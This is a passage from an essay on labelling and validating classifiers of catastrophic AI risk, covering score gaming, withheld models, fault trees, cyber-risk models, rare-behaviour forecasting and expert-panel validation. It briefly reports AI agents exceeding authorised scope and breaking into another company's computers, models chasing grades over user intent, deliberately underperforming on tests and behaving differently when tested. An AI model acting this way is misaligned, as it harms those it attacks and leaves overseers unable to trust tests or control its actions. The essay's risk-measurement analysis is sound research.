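Statisticians can correct for some of these failures. They can give more weight to the held-out systems that most resemble the new one, which handles covariate shift provided that the relation between the features and the label hasn't changed. But weighting doesn't help when no held-out system is similar enough, for example when the held-out agents manage five-hour tasks and the new one manages twelve-hour tasks. Statisticians can also widen the ranges after each miss, if they learn about the misses soon enough.

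Even with exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average across systems. If fewer than one system in ten causes a catastrophe, a classifier that always answers "no catastrophe" satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every catastrophe.

### When the score changes what happens

If regulators act on a risk score, developers have a reason to change the features it uses. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training on cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and only six of them were in the range from two to four hours, most of them from such contests. A larger set of tasks makes this harder. A developer gaming a risk score would instead want to change the features in the direction that looks safe.

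Improvement on a measured feature can be real. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may well have been better behaved, but an unfamiliar test from somebody else would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI both designed this one and reported the result.

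Safeguards cause a different problem because they can prevent the outcome the classifier predicted. Suppose 100 systems each have a 20% chance of contributing to a serious break-in. The classifier scores them correctly, the regulator orders strict monitoring, and only two break-ins follow. If the designers retrain on these results without recording the monitoring, the classifier will learn to assign such systems a 2% risk. A regulator who then lifts the monitoring should expect 20 break-ins.

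This problem has occurred in hospitals. A program trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Their death rate was lower because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care.

### The missing label of GPT-6.1 Astra

When a developer withholds a system, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank knows which borrowers defaulted, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

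In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributes the decision to safety concerns. OpenAI had published the 0% result for Astra less than four weeks before the news, so a classifier that carried that result over to the next version would have missed the problem.

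Anyone building a training set now has to decide how to handle GPT-6.1 Astra, which was withheld from release. Labeling it "no catastrophe" would attribute to the model safety that came from withholding it. Labeling it "catastrophe" would assume that releasing it would have caused one, which nobody knows. Leaving it out would remove the kind of system on which the regulator most needs data. If developers withheld 10 of 40 systems and the other 30 caused no catastrophe, the share that would have caused one if all 40 had been released is anywhere between 0% and 25%.

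A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. No responsible regulator would run a similar experiment with AI models that might help someone kill thousands of people.

The next version doesn't supply the missing outcome either. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, gives one commentator's impression that the model is brilliant but prone to exceed its instructions and to chase high grades instead of doing what the user meant. Even if GPT-6.2 never caused any harm, we wouldn't know whether GPT-6.1 would also have been safe or whether OpenAI had fixed what was wrong with it.

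### Why a score might still transfer

Some of the changes in new AI systems are fairly regular. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. Individual time horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Designers could give a classifier the trend as well as the latest values, so that an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would not come as a surprise.

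The pace of progress can change, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Even a perfect forecast of capability would deal only with covariate shift, because it would not show how much harm comes with a given capability.

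A better reason for optimism is that some causes of harm change little from one model to the next. Growing a virus takes much the same cells, equipment and skill whichever model gives the advice. A classifier that relied on such causes should therefore stay accurate for longer than one that relied on the developer's name or the wording of a safety report. However, the designers would have to use theory to choose those causes, just as they would to choose the reference class. They could miss a new route to harm, for example if most of the known cases involved models advising people and later models began to act on their own.

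Frequent retraining is the remaining option, and it works for EPSS because new outcomes arrive every month. Designers of an AI classifier could also retrain it whenever new test results or incident reports came in, which would keep the score up to date as a prediction of those tests and reports. But the new data would not show whether the relation between a test result and a catastrophe had changed.

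### Testing forward in time

The usual held-out test splits cases at random, which makes it too easy here. Two versions of one model, released ten weeks apart, can be split between the training and test sets, so the classifier is tested on a system much like one it has already seen. A forward-in-time test, like the one the EPSS developers ran, splits cases by date. The designers might train a classifier on everything known by 31 December 2025, freeze it, score every system released in 2026 and compare the scores with what testers and investigators later found. They must also keep later information out of the training data, such as an old model's score on a benchmark that first appeared in March 2026.

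A test like this would show whether the classifier can predict proxy labels for systems it has never seen. Separate results for systems released three, six and twelve months after the freeze would show how quickly it loses accuracy and how often it needs retraining. The designers should also compare it with simple methods, such as extrapolating the trend in a straight line, because a complicated classifier that predicts no better than these has learned little of use. The test would also need accurate labels. Cotra's forecast was a small forward test, and the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the old trend had failed.

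Success in 2026 would also measure how well one rule had fitted both the 2025 and the 2026 systems, but the λ for 2026 and 2027 would still be unknown. If no regulator had acted on the scores during the test, the test would not show how developers respond to them, and it would have no outcomes for the systems developers withheld. It would also provide no evidence about a model that recognised the tests and behaved differently in them.

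A five-year target like the one for model M adds another delay. To finish a forward test by the end of November 2026, the designers would have had to start with the systems of November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

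## Can catastrophic risk be split into steps with observable outcomes?

Model M's label remains undetermined until 2032, but a catastrophe usually requires several failures, some of which happen every month without causing a disaster. If a classifier's designers could estimate the probability of each step from these ordinary failures, they could combine the results into a probability for the whole sequence. Nuclear engineers tried this in the early 1970s, when they had to estimate how often a reactor core would melt in a type of plant that had never had a meltdown.

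### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. If a nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators, it loses emergency power only when generator A and generator B both fail, which engineers draw as an AND gate. Generator A fails if its starter breaks, its fuel line clogs, or a technician leaves a valve shut, which they draw as an OR gate. Starters, fuel lines and valves break often, in factories as well as power plants, so engineers can count their failures. If each generator fails to start one time in 20, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 400.

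An event tree starts from a triggering event and works forward. Say the plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years. The generators then start or they don't. If neither starts, workers usually restore the power in time, but one time in ten they don't, and the core melts. Multiplying along the worst branch gives the chance of a meltdown in any one year:

1/20 × 1/400 × 1/10 = 1/80,000

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Two generators that burn diesel from the same delivery can both stop because the fuel is bad. If that happens one time in 200, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 0.75%, and the meltdown rate triples. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned the cables of many safety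 systems.

### The Reactor Safety Study

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, some officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. A press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

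Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the error bounds on those probabilities were "greatly understated", partly because data were lacking and partly because the study could not quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The NRC no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it let its staff use the trees to compare accident sequences or designs where the data were good enough.

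The industry's defenders accepted most of these criticisms but thought the study had probably overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews for the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also finds that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had listed small coolant leaks and operator errors as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The study's trees were therefore right about a dangerous path, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

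### Accident precursors

An event tree can also help estimate how likely a near miss was to become an accident. Since 1979, the NRC has reviewed reports from operating reactors for accident precursors, which are events that complete part of a path to core damage. Its analysts enter what happened into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

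If our plant loses outside power and generator A fails to start, core damage follows only if generator B and the repair workers also fail. If those failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.5%. Including the possibility of bad fuel raises it to about 1.4%, because generator A's failure is a sign that the fuel may be bad. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but NRC analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

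A classifier trained on "meltdown" and "no meltdown" would get the same label for Davis-Besse as for a plant with a clean inspection. Precursor analysis would label the two plants differently. It would also help raters decide how far they may change the details of an incident when they judge the near misses discussed earlier. An event tree sets that limit in advance, because only the steps that haven't happened yet may vary.

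However, the calculation needs a model of the plant, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. If AI agents break into a software company, investigators can establish which defences failed. To calculate a conditional probability of catastrophe, they would also need to know how often such agents alter the software they find, how often the company misses the change and how many hospitals install the altered software. Jackson and colleagues add that AI precursors are not well documented, so analysts often lack even the facts about what happened.

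### A risk model for AI in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt these methods to AI and use cyberattacks as their test case. The procedure has six steps:

1. The modelers combine kinds of attacker, target and attack. Their lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, from which they choose a few that are plausible and either common in the record or likely to change with AI.
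2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They then divide the probability of success among the steps of the attack.
3. They estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. This is the baseline.
4. They choose capability indicators, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to each factor.
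5. They ask experts what each factor would be at about five levels of capability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve.
6. They run a simulation. The computer picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that the expert considered plausible, and calculates the year's damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible damage.

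In a made-up scenario without AI, 20 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, for a total of $20 million a year. With AI, 30 groups each attempt 15 attacks, 8% succeed, and each success causes $2.5 million in damage. The total is $90 million, 4.5 times as much, although no single factor has grown by more than 60%. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

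The companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. But the researchers rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario. For the others, the team used language models to simulate experts, and these often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than the humans did.

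The baseline can draw partly on recorded attacks, but the fifth step, which connects a benchmark score to a change in risk, relies on opinion. In one check of the baseline figures, the team secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read the figures carefully, but a reviewer can recognize an implausible number without knowing the correct one.

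The output also isn't yet a probability of catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 billion in damage adds only $10,000 to the average loss per attack, which experts would hardly notice when estimating an average of $2 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover uncertainty about the average and would probably understate the total if a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage. They recommend modeling such tail risks separately.

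### Five steps at 30% each

Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI system to complete five steps, and that experts give each one a probability of 30%. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing all five is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

If the steps are completely dependent, so that a system able to do one can do them all, the probability is 30%. The same five estimates can therefore give answers that differ by more than a factor of 100.

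AI capabilities probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malware is also likely to be good at helping it avoid detection. The two skills draw on the same training, and a new model usually improves at both. Say there is a 25% chance that a system is strong, with a 90% chance of completing each step, and a 75% chance that it is weak, with a 10% chance. Each step still has an overall probability of 30%, but the probability of completing all five is now

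0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 14.8%

That is about 60 times the figure for independent steps.

Multiplying the estimates still gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In this example, the correct estimates are 30%, 70%, 87%, 90% and 90%, because a system that has completed two steps is almost certainly a strong one. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates of this kind, but an expert who considers each step by itself will write 30% five times. The method also holds the AI model's benchmark performance fixed, which removes some but not all of the dependence between steps. If testers underestimate a model because they gave it poor tools or it deliberately did badly, they will underestimate its chances at every step. The team expects that an explicit parameter for this possibility would matter more than any other.

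Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative routes, where it lowers the probability of success. If an attacker needs only one of five routes to work and each has a 30% chance, the probability of success is 83% if the routes are independent and 30% if they are completely dependent. A modeler therefore can't correct for dependence just by raising the final number. Estimating every pairwise dependence is also laborious, since ten parameters have 45 pairs.

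### Bands and networks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that risk estimates for AI can be so precise. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they point out that engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's transformers and breakers, but can't divide a neural network into parts in the same way. An AI system may also fail in a way no one anticipated. Assessors using their method start with a broad list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and points of contact with the world, trace paths from these to harm, and also work backward from possible harms. They then place likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions.

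This makes it harder to leave out a whole class of danger, and the probability bands better reflect what assessors know. But combining them produces a very wide range. If a path has three conditional probabilities, each between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine the steps of a chosen attack. The threshold proposal focuses more on the surrounding system, including defences, and on updating the estimate as evidence arrives.

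Expert opinion enters such a network as imaginary trials, like the priors described earlier. An expert might put a step's probability at 30% with a confidence worth ten trials, which counts as three successes in ten. If testers then run 20 real trials and 12 succeed, the estimate becomes (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%, and the network recalculates everything that depends on that step. The network can also represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects many steps. But a node with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, few of which will have any data. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

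### What the models leave out

A tree or network covers only the paths its modelers thought of. They can add a "leak" term, a probability for everything they left out, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also admit that their selection favours attacks that are already common. As an example of what it may miss, they mention an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm, which could cause more harm than another year of ordinary ransomware.

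If the modelled scenarios together have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance from all scenarios is at least 2%, because adding a missing scenario can only raise the total. Participants in the workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may produce only lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is already unacceptable and help compare defences, but it can't show that a system is safe. It is a true lower bound only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios are right, and the dispute over the Reactor Safety Study shows that competent engineers can disagree about such estimates by a factor of ten or more.

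### From frequent to rare behaviour

Some of the steps are actions by an AI model, which developers can observe in large numbers. But a test may contain 1,000 prompts, while the finished product answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what will happen at a larger scale.

An ordinary test records whether a single reply to each prompt was harmful. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, the probability is 0.01%, but a test that samples one reply per prompt will almost certainly record a refusal.

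For each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the team had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. In most of the experiments, the team then calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the language model's own probabilities. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled many replies to each prompt and checked them for a keyword that would indicate a harmful answer.

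To extrapolate, the team used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, for a score calculated from each prompt's elicitation probability *p*:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

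If one prompt in *n* has a score of at least ψ, the pattern implies that for large *n*

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line, so the team can fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to larger values of *n*. Here is an invented example for a test of 1,000 prompts:

| Share of prompts at or above this level | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
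| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros in the second column. The worst prompt in the test hardly ever works, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that works about one time in ten.

The team used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 held-out prompts, and 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When it used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's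 method.

Low probabilities can also add up. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is more than 99%. The team forecast this total risk too, for up to 500,000 replies.

These are forward predictions with known answers, which is unusual among methods for estimating AI risk. But the comparisons reached at most about a thousand times the size of the original test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extension. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, unlike those of a criminal who learns which requests fail and changes his approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 7,725 prompts, using 30% for estimation and 70% to stand in for later use, so it extrapolates to only a little more than twice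 as many prompts.

The forecast also covers only the rare reply, not a disaster that might follow from it. As with the text filters discussed earlier, the harm depends on who is using the model.

Applying the same statistics to the damage from AI incidents would not close that gap, because the method assumes that the largest values follow the same pattern as the merely large ones. That assumption is reasonable for a single model answering similar prompts, but a catastrophic loss may come from a different mechanism than smaller losses do, like the faulty update to a whole fleet of cars mentioned earlier.

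### Which quantities could be labels

All of these methods mix things that somebody can record with things that somebody has to judge:

| Method | Could become labels | Remains judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | How often parts and safeguards fail in use | Which paths to include, and which failures share a cause |
| Precursor analysis | How far an incident went and which defences failed | The chance that the remaining defences would have failed |
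| Six-step AI risk model | Benchmark scores, recorded attacks and losses, success at single steps in tests | How a benchmark score changes each factor |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Test results and incidents that support an estimate | The likelihood and severity bands |
| Bayesian-network thresholds | The state of any node that testers or investigators can observe | The arrows, the nodes without data and the threshold itself |
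| Forecasts of rare behaviour | The measured chance of a reply, and its frequency in later use | Whether later prompts resemble the test, and what a reply leads to |

A classifier trained on the middle column would learn to predict steps, and some of its predictions would be easy to check. For example, one of the models by Murray and colleagues predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise noticeably once AI systems master BountyBench. Security firms count such attacks, but they would have trouble proving that AI caused an increase, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time.

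The first and last steps of the hypothetical attack on a regional electricity grid have good labels. Tests and incident reports show how often AI agents break into office networks, and death records from winter blackouts show how many people die when the heating fails. In between, the agent has to get from the office network to the control systems, and the operators have to fail to restore power for nine days. Testers can build a realistic copy of a control room for the first of these steps, but most of the data on restoring power come from storms. Unlike a storm, an intelligent attacker can wait for repair crews to finish and then cut the power again, so those data would probably understate the danger of an attack.

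## What would a valid set of labels have to satisfy?

Engineers can check a flood-risk model against a century of flood records, but no such records exist for catastrophic AI risk. A model of that risk is meant to help prevent the events that would supply them. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. A classifier and its labels have the same problem. If a regulator restricts AI model M because of the classifier's score and no catastrophe follows, the score may have been right and the restriction effective, or M may never have been dangerous.

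The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve the dilemma, but they suggested some checks that don't require a catastrophe.

### Checks without a catastrophe

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. Modelers should vary each input over its whole plausible range, because doubling every input can understate the importance of a very uncertain one. Suppose a risk model adds the annual probabilities of two routes to catastrophe, 2% for a cyberattack and 0.02% for an engineered pathogen. Doubling the cyberattack estimate raises the total from 2.02% to 4.02%, while doubling the pathogen estimate raises it only to 2.04%. But if experts think the pathogen estimate could be 200 times too low, the pathogen's probability could be 4%, which would nearly triple the total to 6%.

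Another check is whether the factors keep the same order of importance when the estimates come from different experts. Workshop participants suggested ranking the factors by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Suppose AI raises the number of criminal groups from 20 to 30 and the yearly damage per group from $1 million to $2 million, so total damage rises from $20 million to $60 million. Changing the number of groups first adds $10 million, and the higher damage per group then adds $30 million. In the opposite order, each change adds $20 million. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, $15 million for the number of groups and $25 million for the damage per group.

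If a second panel's estimates also put damage per group first, the ranking is stable. Jackson and colleagues treat stability as a sign that a model is internally coherent, but not as proof that it is accurate. Two panels that overlooked the same defence could produce the same ranking.

Jackson and colleagues propose validating a risk model's components against outside evidence. They would compare the model's estimates with the results of uplift trials before adding those results to the model, because results already used to build a model can't test it. For example, the forecasters' median for the 2025 wet-lab trial was about five times too high, so a risk model that used that forecast would have failed this check.

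Correct components can still give a wrong total if the modelers misjudge how the components depend on each other, as in the earlier example of five steps at 30% each.

### Each use needs its own evidence

Psychologists and educators have long had to justify scores for things nobody can observe, such as intelligence. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that they should validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. Whoever proposes it should set out every inference between the test answers and the conclusion, so that others can judge whether each one is plausible, and should give more support for more ambitious claims.

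Someone might make three claims about model M using the same classifier:

- M will complete about 14 of the 20 tasks in next month's hacking test.
- M is more dangerous than model N.
- M has a 3% chance of contributing to a catastrophe before March 2032.

The test alone will settle the first claim. The second also needs evidence that the tasks matter to real attackers, and that differences in users and safeguards don't reverse the order. The third needs all of this plus evidence about how often attacks by such users kill more than 50 people. A classifier could have an excellent record on the first claim without ever having been checked on the third.

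Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. A set of labels that was good enough for 2024 chatbots might therefore need new evidence before anyone uses it for agents that work unsupervised for days.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer programs that score people, such as COMPAS, which is used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its framework includes five kinds of evidence that a catastrophic-risk data set would need.

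Content evidence shows that the labels cover everything the concept includes and nothing else. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. Labels for California's definition of catastrophic risk would lack content validity if they came only from virology tests, because the definition also covers cyberattacks and systems that evade control. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an uplift trial can have the same defect if its outcome measures only the part of the work that AI makes easier.

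Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If hacking tests are a good measure of cyber capability, professional hackers who spend a week with each of ten models should rank them in roughly the same order as their test scores. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from any other program that treats arrests as crimes. Similarly, two classifiers trained on developers' risk tiers would tend to agree with each other even if the tiers were wrong.

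Discriminant evidence shows that a score isn't measuring something else. Some American healthcare programs chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their past costs were lower, and they made up only 18% of the patients that one program selected. The predictions were partly measuring access to care. A catastrophic-risk score might similarly measure general ability. We should expect some correlation, since ability and danger are related. But if the score stays the same when a developer releases a guarded model for public download, it isn't measuring the risk of a deployed system.

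Predictive evidence shows that a score predicts something other than the labels. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from an ordinary held-out test, in which a program only has to predict more labels of the same kind. Researchers compared the healthcare program's predicted costs with patients' health, which the program had not used, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. The designers of an AI classifier could check whether its 2027 scores predict which systems contribute to serious break-ins in 2028, though this would not show whether the scores predict catastrophes.

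*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats prediction as one form of criterion validity, which is agreement with an outside standard. Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their review of loss-of-control studies because no established standard exists for properties such as strategic deception. They also couldn't validate their own rules for combining ratings, since that would require knowing how plausible loss of control is. They published the rules and tested whether other thresholds would change their conclusions.

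Consequential evidence shows what happens when people act on a score. Many American school districts used changes in pupils' test results to score teachers and sometimes to decide who kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. If a regulator excused low-scoring AI models from inspection, developers might stop running voluntary tests that could raise a score. The number of dangerous models that escape inspection would then rise, even if every label in the original data set was correct.

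Scholars disagree about whether such consequences are part of validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, includes them. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are separate concerns that need different methods. A regulator needs both kinds of support, whether or not both count as validity. Cizek's separation is convenient for people building a data set, though, because they can't foresee every use that others will make of the labels.

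### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried to validate estimates of quantities that nobody can observe, such as an attacker's chance of success with a given AI model. They ran Delphi studies with language models instead of human experts and gave each model a role, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence analyst.

Lorenz and Fritz set two conditions that any reliable method must meet. Its estimates must be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers. The estimates must also improve when the method is given relevant information and get worse when that information is removed. Failing either condition disqualifies the method. Lorenz and Fritz count sensible written reasons and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

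For questions with known answers, the researchers used three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. Cybench had results for 20 agents and CyberGym for 23. For each agent in turn, the researchers hid its success rate, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other rates and descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. BountyBench supplied 30 more rates, for ten agents on three types of task. The panels answered in a single round, without Delphi feedback.

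Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated the true rates very well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other rates. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain their accuracy. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench rates without any context, the errors were 4.2 times as large for GPT-5.1 and 2.7 times as large for Opus 4.1.

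The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look, because agents succeed at repairing flaws far more often than at finding them. Guessing the average success rate for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type of task, the panels' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the true rates.

To test how the panel responded to evidence, the researchers withheld the identities of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values are not surprising, because a panel with no other information will tend to guess near the average of the rates it can see, and that average is lower when the hidden agent is strong.

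Removing evidence made the estimates much worse, as the second condition requires. This also shows that the panels depended heavily on knowing which agents they were comparing. They could place GPT-4o between two familiar agents, but they would have less knowledge to draw on with a new kind of system.

The panels were not as good at judging their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert gave a plausible range as well as an estimate, and the true rate fell inside the range in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading these ranges as confidence intervals. On CyberGym, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had been shown, which is the kind of agent a regulator would most want estimates for.

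The comparison with human experts showed a similar pattern. In a ransomware scenario, the simulated panels gave probabilities close to the human ones but differed on how many criminal groups would take part if AI became much more capable. From a baseline of 10 groups, the human median was 30, the GPT-5.1 median 27 and the Opus 4.1 median 175.

### Why good proxy results are not enough

An error of five percentage points matters little when an agent's success rate is 40%, but if the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, the same error could produce an estimate of 5.3%, nearly 18 times the true value. The benchmarks mostly can't test accuracy for probabilities that small. BountyBench and Cybench each have 40 tasks, so the lowest success rate above zero they can record is 2.5%. A panel could be excellent at predicting benchmark success rates and still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1%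 risk.

The benchmarks also test only whether a panel knows how AI agents compare with one another, not what it knows about attackers and defences.

Passing a necessary test may therefore barely change how much we should trust a panel's catastrophe estimates. Suppose we start with a 30% belief that they are accurate to within a factor of three. A panel that accurate would pass the benchmark tests 95% of the time, and a less accurate one would still pass 80% of the time. After a pass, our belief should be

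(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) ≈ 34%

A failure would have lowered it to about 10%. Tests like these are worth running because they are good at exposing bad methods, but Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that none of their evidence is final proof.

### What a defensible data set would contain

Dataset builders should write out the target in full before collecting labels and check that others read it the same way. In the ransomware study, the worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. When asked for the average ransom, the human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. This threefold difference came from the wording. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

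The data set also needs a complete list of systems, including those that never caused trouble, with monthly figures on how many people and agents use each one. For attacks, it should record whether AI was involved. According to Jackson and colleagues, public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Collecting data on attacks without AI is especially urgent, because such attacks will become harder to find as criminals adopt AI. After that, a well-controlled uplift trial may be the only way to find out what attackers could have done without AI.

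Capability, exposure, safeguards and harm need separate labels, because a single label of "high risk" would hide which of them had changed.

Raters should work independently of the developer and of each other. Workshop participants objected to the same organisation selling services to a developer and later auditing it. Raters can easily lose their independence from each other, even when they score separately. Three researchers separately scored the loss-of-control studies, but a language model had also listed possible problems with each study, and no strict rule kept the raters from seeing its lists before scoring. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the raters a partly shared input.

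Several raters can make up for low reliability if their errors are independent. If the ratings of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.31, the agreement between the two MIT reviewers on severity, it takes nine raters to reach 0.8.

The ransom question also shows why the data set should keep the answers from every round. Only one simulated expert on the Opus 4.1 panel read the question correctly, and it answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that the others had given much lower figures, this expert cut its estimate to $275,000, which brought the panel's answers closer together.

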